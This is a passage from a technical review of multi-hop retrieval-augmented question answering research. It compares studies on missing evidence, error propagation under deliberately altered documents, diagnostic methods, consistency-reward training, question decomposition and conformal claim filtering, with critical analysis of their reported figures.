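Reranking raised accuracy by nine points without giving the generator more text per search. Many of the needed passages were therefore in BM25's top 20 but outside its top three. Reranking only at flagged hops worked almost as well and needed half as many extra searches.

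On three-hop questions, adding passages at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while adding them only at flagged hops raised it by 2.1 points. The unneeded passages may have distracted the model at later hops.

Mo and colleagues argue that extraction failures limit what retrieval can achieve, because reranking raised accuracy by 25.3 points where it addressed a missing passage and slightly lowered it where the gold passage was already present. The second result is nearly true by definition, since a search cannot recover a passage that the system already has. The 27.3% figure also cannot be a limit on final accuracy. If that share of hops were unsolvable and the failures were independent, only about 44% of questions would have every fact available, but the plain system answered 52% correctly and reranking raised this to 61%.

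The 68.7% accuracy on questions without flagged hops, where the passages seemed to contain everything needed, is a better guide to the limit. It is still an uncertain guide, because those questions tend to be shorter and the classifier makes mistakes. A stronger generator could also exceed it.

Changing the search alone produced an even larger gain in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), where a 7-billion-parameter model answered 30.4% of 500 MuSiQue questions exactly right with BM25 and 45.0% with a commercial search service. The service may have searched a different collection, so some of the gain could come from better sources instead of better ranking.

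### Damaging one hop on purpose

Observing a failed run cannot establish which hop caused the failure, because a poor search at hop 3 may result from a mistake at hop 1. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) created failures with a known cause by taking questions that an agent had answered correctly and damaging the evidence at one hop. The agent then continued from that hop and could search again, change its plan or give up.

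They damaged the documents in two ways. Structural damage meant removing the documents, replacing them with irrelevant ones, or adding a false or outdated claim. The other kind meant changing a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. The table gives the recovery rate, the share of damaged runs that still ended in the right answer.

| Damage | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, three-hop MuSiQue questions | 82% of 240 | 84% of 224 | 82% of 120 |
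| Structural, HotpotQA | 96% of 248 | 98% of 128 | Not tested |
| One changed fact, both benchmarks | 71% of 311 | 70% of 168 | 27% of 48 (MuSiQue only) |

The agent (Claude Haiku 4.5 in the structural tests) recovered from most failed hops, whereas the simple product model assumes that one failed hop makes the whole chain fail. Missing or irrelevant documents are easy to notice, so the agent can search again. A changed fact is harder to notice, and at the last hop there may be no later search to reveal it. However, the low recovery rate at hop 3 is based on only 48 cases, and the changed-fact tests also used a different retriever and a second model, GPT-4o-mini.

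The experiment made recovery easy. Each question had its own small collection, which still contained the undamaged documents, so a second search could find them. A false page in a company's files would still be there the next time the agent looked. On the other hand, the researchers did not restart any undamaged runs as a control. The agent's word choice was partly random, so some runs might have failed even without the damage.

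Errors rarely spread by simple copying. Of the 301 runs that had a later query, only 19 (6%) repeated the false value in it. Of the 48 runs with a changed fact at hop 3, eight repeated the false value and 27 failed in some other way. Simple copying was most common when the changed fact was the final answer (15%), compared with 7% for bridge entities. Errors spread less than Jiang and colleagues suggested when they planted false documents, but some of the replacements were probably too implausible for the model to use.

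### One damaged chain

A three-hop MuSiQue question asks for the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. In the undamaged run, the agent searched for Husodo's birth country and found Indonesia. It then searched for the commission, found East Timor, and searched for East Timor's president. Its answer, Francisco Guterres, matched the reference.

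Pothuru and colleagues then changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the documents from hop 2, which left the agent with a person's name where it needed a country. The agent went through three more rounds without using "Chris Harrison" in any query, then reported that the documents did not provide the president's name. The false fact kept the agent from completing the chain, but the agent did not build on it. A plausible replacement, such as another country, might have led to a confident wrong answer.

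The researchers gave the failed run to four diagnostic methods that try to name the damaged hop:

- The coverage method checks how many words of the right final answer appear in each hop's documents, and names the earliest hop with too few. It named hop 1, where the documents about Husodo had no reason to mention Guterres.
- An LLM judge that read the whole run named hop 3, where the failure became visible.
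- The single-hop repair method redoes the search at one hop, keeps the others as they were and asks for a new answer. It correctly named hop 2.
- The repair-and-rerun method also redoes one search, but then lets the agent continue afresh. It named hop 1.

The last method tries hop 1 first and then reruns every later hop, which removes the error at hop 2. If the new run gives the right answer, the method identifies hop 1 as the point of failure even though nothing was wrong there.

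### Why 91% accuracy can mean very little

The coverage method's accuracy at hop 1 was 0.91, which looks impressive until one sees the other hops. Structural damage on MuSiQue produced exactly 100 failed runs, so the numbers of correct diagnoses are easy to compare:

| Diagnostic method | Hop 1 (43 failures) | Hop 2 (36) | Hop 3 (21) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 39 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
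| LLM judge | 11 | 9 | 9 | 29 |
| Single-hop repair | 22 | 9 | 10 | 41 |
| Always naming hop 1 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

The coverage method named hop 1 in 96 of the 100 cases. It was usually right when the damage was at hop 1 and always wrong when it was elsewhere. Always naming hop 1 would have done better than any of the three methods, but only because hop 1 happened to have the most failures. Random guessing among three hops would get about 33 right, more than the LLM judge did.

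These samples are small. The failures at hop 3 came from ten questions, since one question could receive four types of damage, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy on them runs from 19% to 71%. The questions also differed from hop to hop, so the table doesn't show how the same question becomes harder to diagnose as the damage moves.

With a single changed fact, the judge did better, naming the right hop in 43%, 49% and 57% of failures at hops 1, 2 and 3. Single-hop repair scored 88% at hop 1 and 59% at hop 2, while repair-and-rerun scored 92% at hop 1 and 14% at hop 2. The researchers allowed two attempts per run, starting with the earliest hop, so neither repair method has a meaningful score at hop 3.

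All four methods also had access to the correct final answer, which a company investigating a real failure might not have. A developer who uses a language model to find the faulty hop in a log should therefore treat the result as a guess and check it.

### Half of the wrong answers, or two-thirds

Other researchers sort wrong answers by cause. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*, built a system that writes a short Python program for each question. The program stores each intermediate answer in a variable and uses it in the next search. The researchers classified 100 wrong HotpotQA answers by hand and attributed about half to missing evidence. The next largest group was errors in intermediate steps that spoiled later ones, followed by refusals to answer. Errors in the program made up about 5%.

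One failure could fall into either of two categories, depending on the sorting rule. A question asked for the 2001 population of the city where Kirton End is located. The system found that Kirton End was in Kirton, Lincolnshire, but the search for the city returned "unknown". It then searched for "Population of unknown in the 2001 census" and answered 12,790, the population of an unrelated place. Shi and colleagues use this case to illustrate a spreading error, but it began with a failed search, so it could also count as missing evidence.

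Other failures clearly have nothing to do with search. When asked whether Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers was from England, the system correctly answered "no" for Roth and "yes" for Childers, but then gave "Neither" as its final answer.

*π-CoT* (2025) shows how much the rule for sorting errors matters. The method turns a question into a small logic program and fills it with facts from retrieved passages. In 36.4% of wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the system retrieved a passage but failed to extract the needed fact from it. This failure was the first thing to go wrong in only 0.4% of wrong answers. Reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

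The table compares five sets of counts. *PRISM* (2025), a system of cooperating language-model agents, counts any answer that doesn't exactly match the reference as a failure.

| Study | Benchmark | What it counts | Share with missing evidence | How it assigns a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | HotpotQA | 100 wrong answers | About 50% | By hand |
| *PRISM* | HotpotQA | Answers without an exact match | About 63% | At least one gold passage missing |
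| *PRISM* | MuSiQue | 181 answers without an exact match | About 47% | At least one gold passage missing |
| *Beyond Retrieval Failure* | MuSiQue | 551 wrong answers | 69% | First match in a fixed order |
| Mo and colleagues, stricter count | MuSiQue | 3,259 hops without the needed fact | 82% | Gold passage missing at that hop |

The shares on MuSiQue range from 47% to 82%, but the studies don't count the same things. Exact match marks some correct answers as wrong because they are worded differently, which raises the number of errors that occur despite complete evidence. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* first excludes runs where its two scoring methods disagree or the system refuses to answer, even if those runs also lacked a passage. Mo and colleagues count hops whether or not the final answer was right, so their figure can't be compared directly with a share of wrong answers. The systems also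 differ in how well they search, and better search lowers the share of errors due to missing evidence even if the generator is no worse.

### Bad searches and bad queries

Missing evidence becomes a larger share of failures as chains get longer. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, it accounted for 62% of wrong answers to two-hop questions, 73% for three hops and 81% for four. The method may explain part of this rise. The researchers could match only 87.9% of MuSiQue's gold paragraphs to their collection, and a question with more hops is more likely to need an unmatched one. If they counted unmatched paragraphs as never retrieved, this would increase the share attributed to missing evidence with each added hop.

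*Knowing When to Ask* gives a more detailed breakdown that does not depend on this matching. Two annotators sorted 100 wrong MuSiQue answers and separated reasonable queries that brought back useless passages from queries that were badly formed:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Two hops (45) | Three hops (35) | Four hops (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable query, useless passages | 47% | 49% | 50% |
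| Badly formed query | 4% | 17% | 30% |
| Fact lost when the model summarised a passage | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| Facts combined wrongly | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| Right facts, wrong final answer | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Other | 4% | 3% | 0% |

The first two rows add up to 51%, 66% and 80%, close to the shares of missing evidence in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*. Almost all the increase comes from bad queries. The search engine fails at a steady rate, but later queries have to include facts from earlier hops, and the system increasingly gets them wrong. The four-hop column contains only 20 answers, six with bad queries, so the exact rate is uncertain.

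In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, an agent was asked who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. The agent settled on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and spent its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. The collection contained both facts needed to answer the question, but the agent's queries went wrong and it never searched for Douglass's marriage.

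To find out how common this is, the researchers gave the agent a checklist of open sub-questions and left the retriever unchanged. Any passage the agent found only with the checklist must therefore have been retrievable without it. With the checklist, wrong answers classed as missing evidence fell from 382 to 234 out of 1,000 questions.

The real drop in missing-evidence errors may be much smaller. When the agent answered too early, with a passage still missing, the mistake counted as a reasoning error with the checklist but as missing evidence without it. Reasoning errors rose from 52 to 138, and if all 138 lacked a passage, missing-evidence errors would have fallen only from 382 to 372. Counting the gold passages that each version retrieved, whatever its final answer, would show how much the checklist improved the search.

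## Changes to training and search, and which questions they help

If bad searches cause most failures on multi-hop questions, better search should improve results on MuSiQue more than on questions that need only one lookup. If the generator's sensitivity to wording causes many of the failures, training the generator should help even when the search stays the same. Researchers have tried both changes. Others leave the system unchanged and either choose among its answers or withhold the doubtful parts.

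### A reward for agreeing

In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, the researchers trained the generator of their plain RAG system to give the same answer to every wording of a question. They call the trained system Con-RAG. The training has four steps:

1. A language model writes six rewordings of a training question, and the retriever fetches five documents for each.
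2. The generator writes four answers to each wording, with some randomness in its word choice, which makes 24 answers.
3. Each answer earns a reward for sharing words with the 20 answers to the other five wordings.
4. The generator becomes more likely to write answers whose reward was above the average for their wording.

On short-answer benchmarks, the reward also includes the answer's token F1 against the reference answer y*. For the j-th answer to wording i, written o_ij, the total is

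$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{4} s(o_{ij}, o_{um}) + \text{F1}(o_{ij}, y^{*}),$$

where s is the BLEU overlap between two answers. To save computing time, the researchers compared each answer with only three of the 20, taken at random from three different wordings.

Suppose the question is who succeeded the first president of Namibia. Of the other 20 answers, 15 are "Sam Nujoma", which answers only the first hop, and five are "Hifikepunye Pohamba". A new answer of "Sam Nujoma" gets 0.75 for agreement and 0 for accuracy. "Hifikepunye Pohamba" gets 0.25 for agreement and 1 for accuracy, so the correct answer scores higher even though it is less common.

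This works only if the generator sometimes finds the right answer. When all four answers to one wording of a question are wrong, the accuracy reward barely separates them, and training favours the most common wrong answer. That probably happened often on MuSiQue, where the untrained Llama system answered 12% of questions correctly by relaxed match.

### What the training improved

The table compares Con-RAG with the plain system and with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the same Llama model learns to imitate the reference answer for each rewording. Accuracy is exact match, except on ELI5, where an LLM judge decided whether each answer was correct. Consistency is the end-to-end score. All figures are percentages.

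| Benchmark | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, Con-RAG | Consistency, plain | Consistency, fine-tuned | Consistency, Con-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56 | 24 | 77 | 77.8 | 58.2 | 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | 37 | 39.7 | 45 | 62.5 | 70.5 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28 | 33 | 39 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 77.8 |
| MuSiQue | 8 | 22 | 23 | 48.2 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ELI5 | 74 | 51 | 78 | 62.8 | 40.8 | 72.7 |

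Con-RAG has the best scores on every benchmark, but the agreement reward does not account for all of the improvement. On MuSiQue, Con-RAG raised exact match by 15 points and consistency by 24, while ordinary fine-tuning raised them by 14 and 21. Similarly, Qwen's exact match rose from 4% to 25% with fine-tuning and to 27% with Con-RAG. Most of the gain in accuracy could therefore come from training on MuSiQue's reference answers, which both methods used.

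With the same retriever, the trained generator got nearly three times as many MuSiQue answers exactly right as the untrained one. Relaxed match doubled from 12% to 25%, which still left three-quarters of the answers wrong, but a change in answer format cannot explain the whole gain. The untrained generator must have failed to use some of the evidence or knowledge it had, unless training mainly taught it what a typical MuSiQue answer looks like and to guess instead of declining.

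On TriviaQA, answer format explains much more of the gain. Exact match rose by 21 points, but relaxed match rose by only nine, from 74% to 83%. Many of the new exact matches were probably answers that had already contained the reference and only lost the extra words around it.

A separate test with Qwen on TriviaQA supports this reading. Training for agreement alone raised exact match from 42% to 51.5%, which the researchers present as evidence that agreement improves accuracy even without reference answers. But relaxed match rose only from 58% to 59%. It reached 60.4% with training for accuracy alone and 68% with training for both. Training for agreement seems to improve accuracy mainly when it is combined with a reward for matching reference answers.

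The fine-tuned model's 24% on TriviaQA is hard to explain. The researchers argue that imitation penalises correct answers written differently from the reference, such as "16 November 2025" for "November 16th, 2025". But a model that learned the reference's form should match it more often, and relaxed match also fell, from 74% to 29%. The fine-tuning may have gone badly, which would make the model a poor baseline for this benchmark.

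### Steadier reading, unsteady search

Con-RAG's generator was trained on different documents for different wordings of the same question, so it could have learned to handle changes in the search results as well as changes in the question. Giving every wording the same documents shows which of the two it learned. If the trained system no longer reacts to changed documents, using the same ones should not make its answers more consistent.

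| Benchmark | Generator consistency, plain | Generator consistency, Con-RAG | Gain from fixing the documents, plain | Gain from fixing the documents, Con-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88.5 | 93.0 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| HotpotQA | 71.9 | 88.2 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76.4 | 95.5 | 10.9 | 17.7 |
| MuSiQue | 69.7 | 92.7 | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| ELI5 | 74.2 | 80.8 | 11.4 | 8.1 |

After training, the effect of changed documents almost disappeared on TriviaQA. On the multi-hop benchmarks, it did not shrink much, while the generator's sensitivity to wording fell sharply. On MuSiQue, changed documents accounted for about 42% of the disagreement before training and about 74% of the remaining disagreement afterwards.

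This fits the earlier explanation of why the same change in search results harms answers to multi-hop questions more. Training can teach a generator to extract Brigham Young's name from any of several passages, but it cannot teach it to use a passage about Maria Theresa that the search did not return.

### Agreement on wrong answers

After training, 72.3% of pairs of MuSiQue answers agree, but only 25% of answers contain the reference. Both answers in a pair can be right in at most 25% of pairs, so the share that agree although at least one answer is marked wrong is at least

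$$72.3\% - 25\% = 47.3\%.$$

The researchers report the trained system's accuracy only on the original questions, so the calculation assumes it is equally accurate on the reworded ones. The plain system's accuracy differed by one point between the two sets. Relaxed match also rejects some correct answers, so the true share of agreement on wrong answers could be lower.

The same calculation gave at least 37% before training. When two wordings of a MuSiQue question produce the same answer from Con-RAG, that answer is therefore marked wrong at least about two-thirds of the time. On TriviaQA, such answers are marked wrong at least about 9% of the time.

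The researchers accept that their method can make a system consistently wrong. They argue that this is still better than being wrong and inconsistent, because contradictory answers are unpredictable. They report that accuracy rose or held steady in their experiments, and they recommend continuing to measure it.

Their reply is reasonable for a bank that wants to find and correct an error once. It is weaker for someone who checks an answer by rewording the question, because contradictory answers would have warned them of an error. Training for agreement removes this warning but may leave the error.

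### Agreement without a reference answer

For ELI5, the researchers left out the accuracy reward and used only the agreement reward. A generator could earn the agreement reward by giving the same vague reply to every wording of a question, so they added a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

Judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78%, but with about 100 questions that difference could easily be chance. Consistency rose by ten points. With Qwen, accuracy rose from 38% to 58%, but the untrained model had reached 52% with moderate randomness in its word choice, so training may have added little.

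Training a model on Natural Questions also raised its consistency on ELI5 to 69.5%, while its judged accuracy there stayed at 74%. The model had evidently not just memorised stock answers to one benchmark, but it may have learned to write less in general. Training capped long answers at 64 tokens, while the Reddit answers in ELI5 average about 130 words. Shorter answers have fewer points on which to differ, and a judge that checks only for factual errors would not penalise omissions. Counting the nuggets in the model's answers before and after training would show whether it had started leaving information out.

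### Splitting a question before searching

Training the generator does not solve the search problem, so other researchers have changed how systems search. *Reasoning in Trees* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RT-RAG, which splits a question into a tree of sub-questions before retrieving anything. A language model lists what the question asks for, the names it gives and the names it leaves out. It then splits the question into two parts, and splits those again until each needs only one lookup. If one part depends on the answer to the other, the system inserts that answer into it. RT-RAG builds five trees and uses the most common shape.

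To answer one question, the system must name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the eastern coast of the continent where Ulises Solís was born. The first lookup is Solís's birthplace, which the documents do not give, so a system that kept to its original chain of lookups would fail at the first hop. This system instead replaces that lookup with a direct query for the continent. With "North America" it finds John Cabot, and then his son Sebastian.

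The clearest test of splitting limits the depth of the tree and changes nothing else. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, allowing two levels instead of one raised exact match from 46.5% to 62.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 28.5% to 37.0% on MuSiQue and from 45.0% to 49.5% on HotpotQA. Two more levels added at most two points. Scores probably rose least on HotpotQA because many of its questions already contain the words needed to find the second document.

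Splitting a question into sub-questions is not enough on its own. In the same study, a simple system that split each question and retrieved documents for each sub-question averaged 34.8% exact match with Qwen, compared with 37.2% for plain RAG. Splitting may not have helped because a sub-question that depends on an earlier answer, such as one about "the navigator's son", is a poor query until that answer is known.

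PyRAG, which writes each search plan as a Python program, enforces this order through its variables, since a later search cannot run until an earlier one has filled in the name. In the version tested by Shi and colleagues, a different group, a step that returns "unknown" also runs again with ten documents instead of five, which happened for about 20% of HotpotQA questions. PyRAG does not protect against a bad plan, however. The model sometimes writes a single search for a question that needs several, and because the code runs without an error, the plan is not repaired.

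### Gains on one lookup and on several

If the main benefit of searching in rounds is that later queries can use earlier answers, single-hop questions should gain little. To test this, the table compares exact match on PopQA, a single-hop benchmark, between each study's own plain RAG system and its new method. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) presents a trained search system of the same name.

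| Benchmark | PyRAG, 7B model | PyRAG, 72B model | PRO-Step, 7B model | RT-RAG, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 26.7 → 33.5 | 33.2 → 45.5 | 37.4 → 40.5 | Not tested |
| HotpotQA | 28.9 → 34.0 | 36.8 → 52.0 | 31.6 → 38.7 | 43.5 → 51.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.9 → 33.4 | 30.4 → 44.4 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 43.5 → 64.0 |
| MuSiQue | 4.7 → 11.8 | 10.6 → 16.9 | 4.8 → 12.5 | 24.5 → 39.0 |

The plain systems use different retrievers and document collections, so only the change within each cell is meaningful. For example, RT-RAG searched fewer than 2,000 passages per benchmark, while the other two searched Wikipedia.

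PyRAG raised scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA by at least 14 points every time. It also raised scores on PopQA, by 12.3 points with the 72-billion-parameter model, about twice the gain on MuSiQue. PyRAG's second attempt, which uses more documents, can fix a failed single lookup as easily as a failed hop in a chain, so part of its benefit does not come from chaining.

Ratios give a fairer comparison than points, because improvements to each lookup multiply along a chain. PyRAG raised the 7-billion-parameter model's PopQA score by a factor of 1.25. If it had improved every lookup by that factor and done nothing else, two-hop accuracy would have risen by a factor of 1.56. Accuracy actually rose by a factor of 1.77 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.18 on HotpotQA. For PRO-Step, the expected factor is 1.17, and the actual factors were 1.56 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.22 on HotpotQA. The 72-billion-parameter model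 fell short of its expected factor on both datasets.

The calculation is rough because the hops in these benchmarks are not PopQA questions. It suggests that smaller models got better at chaining hops on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while the larger model's gains can be explained without such an improvement.

### Rewarding each step

Training usually rewards search agents only for a correct final answer. A run that looks up the wrong film but reaches the right year by chance therefore gets full credit, while a sound first search gets none if a later one fails. Kim and colleagues tried to correct both problems. They had a large model label every step of 31,728 practice runs as sound or flawed, based on the reasoning and whether the documents supported it. They then trained a smaller model, the step judge, to reproduce these labels.

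During training, the search system proposed several next steps from the same point. It then learned to prefer the steps that the judge approved and that led to better final answers. To isolate the judge's contribution, Kim and colleagues repeated the training with final answers as the only signal. Exact match fell by 2.0 points on PopQA, 1.9 on HotpotQA, 2.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.2 on MuSiQue.

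They conclude that step-level rewards help multi-hop questions in particular. These figures do little to support this, because the judge improved results on a single-hop benchmark as much as on HotpotQA and made almost no difference on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains. It seems that either lucky runs are a minor cause of poor multi-hop performance or the judge could not recognise flawed steps in MuSiQue's harder chains.

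Being able to search again matters much more. In 418 MuSiQue runs, the system's first search missed the gold passage but a later one found it, and the system answered 38.5% of these questions correctly. If the test set had 2,417 questions, which fits the system's scores and is the number Mo and colleagues used, then about 161 of its 302 right answers, more than half, came after a failed first search. This did not require step-level rewards, since an agent trained only on final answers got 38.4% right after such a recovery, although on a different set of questions.

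### Searching widely first

A system that searches one step at a time may settle on the wrong person or film early and never look elsewhere. To prevent this, Li and colleagues designed PAR²-RAG, which plans and runs several broad searches before it searches step by step. With GPT-4.1 on MuSiQue, the full method answered 61.5% of questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for the broad searches alone, 51.6% for the step-by-step search alone, and 49.8% for IRCoT.

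The two kinds of search seem to complement each other. Planned searches can cover everything the question names, but they cannot include a bridge entity that the system has not yet found. Step-by-step search can use that entity once it appears.

The lead over IRCoT on MuSiQue fell from 11.7 points to 4.9 when o3, a better generator, wrote the answers. A model with more knowledge and better reasoning can apparently make up for some missing evidence. On 300 MuSiQue questions, accuracy rose from 61% with three search steps to 68% with seven, then fell to 63% with ten, although that drop could be chance. Li and colleagues did not test a single-hop benchmark, so their results do not show whether planning helps multi-hop questions more than others.

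### Choosing the steadiest answer

*CQC-RAG* uses rewordings of the question to select an answer instead of training the generator. A language model rewrites the question several times, keeping names unchanged. The system retrieves one pool of documents and reorders it for each wording, so different passages rank highest. It then writes an answer for each wording, with the supporting evidence.

Next, a model checks every candidate answer against every wording and gives the probability that the answer is valid. A candidate's score is

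$$S = \mu - \lambda \, \sigma^2,$$

where μ is the mean of these probabilities, σ² is their variance and λ sets the penalty for instability. Suppose one candidate gets 0.8 on all three wordings, and another gets 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The second has the higher mean, 0.83, but with λ at 1 its score falls to 0.78 and the first candidate wins.

The method beat the strongest earlier multi-query method by 4.76 points of exact match on TriviaQA and 9.12 points on MuSiQue. All wordings share one document pool, so the gain does not depend on finding more documents. For some MuSiQue questions, the existing evidence must have been enough to produce the right answer, given a different ordering of the passages or a better way to choose the answer.

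The method assumes that right answers stay convincing across wordings while wrong ones fluctuate. MuSiQue is a difficult case because so much of the agreement there is between wrong answers. Selection can still work if at least one wording produces the right answer and the checking model rates it highly, but not if every wording produces the same wrong answer, such as "Sam Nujoma". Combining the method with Con-RAG might therefore backfire, because training the generator to give the same answer across wordings leaves fewer different answers to choose from.

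### Withholding claims that may be unsupported

A system can also become more reliable by saying less. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* splits each answer into short claims and deletes those with low scores. The score of a claim c in the answer to a question x is

$$R(c) = \max_{d} \, \text{sim}(x, d) \cdot \text{sim}(c, d),$$

where d ranges over the retrieved documents and sim measures the similarity of two embeddings, with negative products counted as zero. A claim scores well if some document resembles both the question and the claim.

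The researchers set the cut-off using answers to practice questions, in which a language model has labelled every claim as supported or not. For each answer, they find the lowest cut-off that leaves only supported claims. They then pick a cut-off strict enough for the required share of those answers. If new questions resemble the practice questions and the labels are right, a 95% target means at least 95% of filtered answers will contain no unsupported claim.

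The guarantee applies to whole answers on average, not to each claim or each question. It does not cover whether an answer is complete or addresses the question. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claim.

The researchers tested the method with up to three rounds of retrieval and 60 questions from each of three benchmarks. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, in per cent:

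| Benchmark | Target | Answers with anything left | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 90 | 78.0 | 60.3 | 89.5 |
| TriviaQA | 95 | 48.4 | 31.1 | 95.1 |
| HotpotQA | 90 | 51.8 | 27.9 | 83.8 |
| HotpotQA | 95 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | 90 | 32.0 | 19.7 | 73.9 |
| Natural Questions | 95 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 71.7 |

At the 95% target, 97.2% of the HotpotQA answers met the standard, but about 89 of every 100 questions got an empty answer. Eight or nine got a fully supported answer, and two or three got one with an unsupported claim. Without any filter, at least 55 of 100 answers were fully supported in every test, so the filter discarded far more good answers than it kept.

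Part of this severity comes from the small practice set. Each run used 30 practice questions, and with so few, the standard formula for a 95% target picks the strictest of the 30 cut-offs, so a single bad answer can set the threshold. That rule should succeed 30 times in 31, or 96.8% of the time, which is close to the 95.8–97.2% the researchers measured. A larger practice set would make the threshold less dependent on one answer.

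The number of hops does not explain the differences between benchmarks, since GPT-4o-mini lost even more on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA. But the scoring rule may still put multi-hop questions at a disadvantage. The Napoleon question can't be answered without the claim that Maria Theresa died in Vienna, but it mentions neither her nor the city, so the document supporting that claim may have little in common with the question. The score would then be low, and the filter might delete a correct hop.

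The experiments did not include ELI5. An explanation usually contains more claims than a short answer, and a single unsupported claim fails the standard, so the filter would probably have to cut even more. The remaining text might be accurate but no longer answer a question such as how jellyfish live without a brain.
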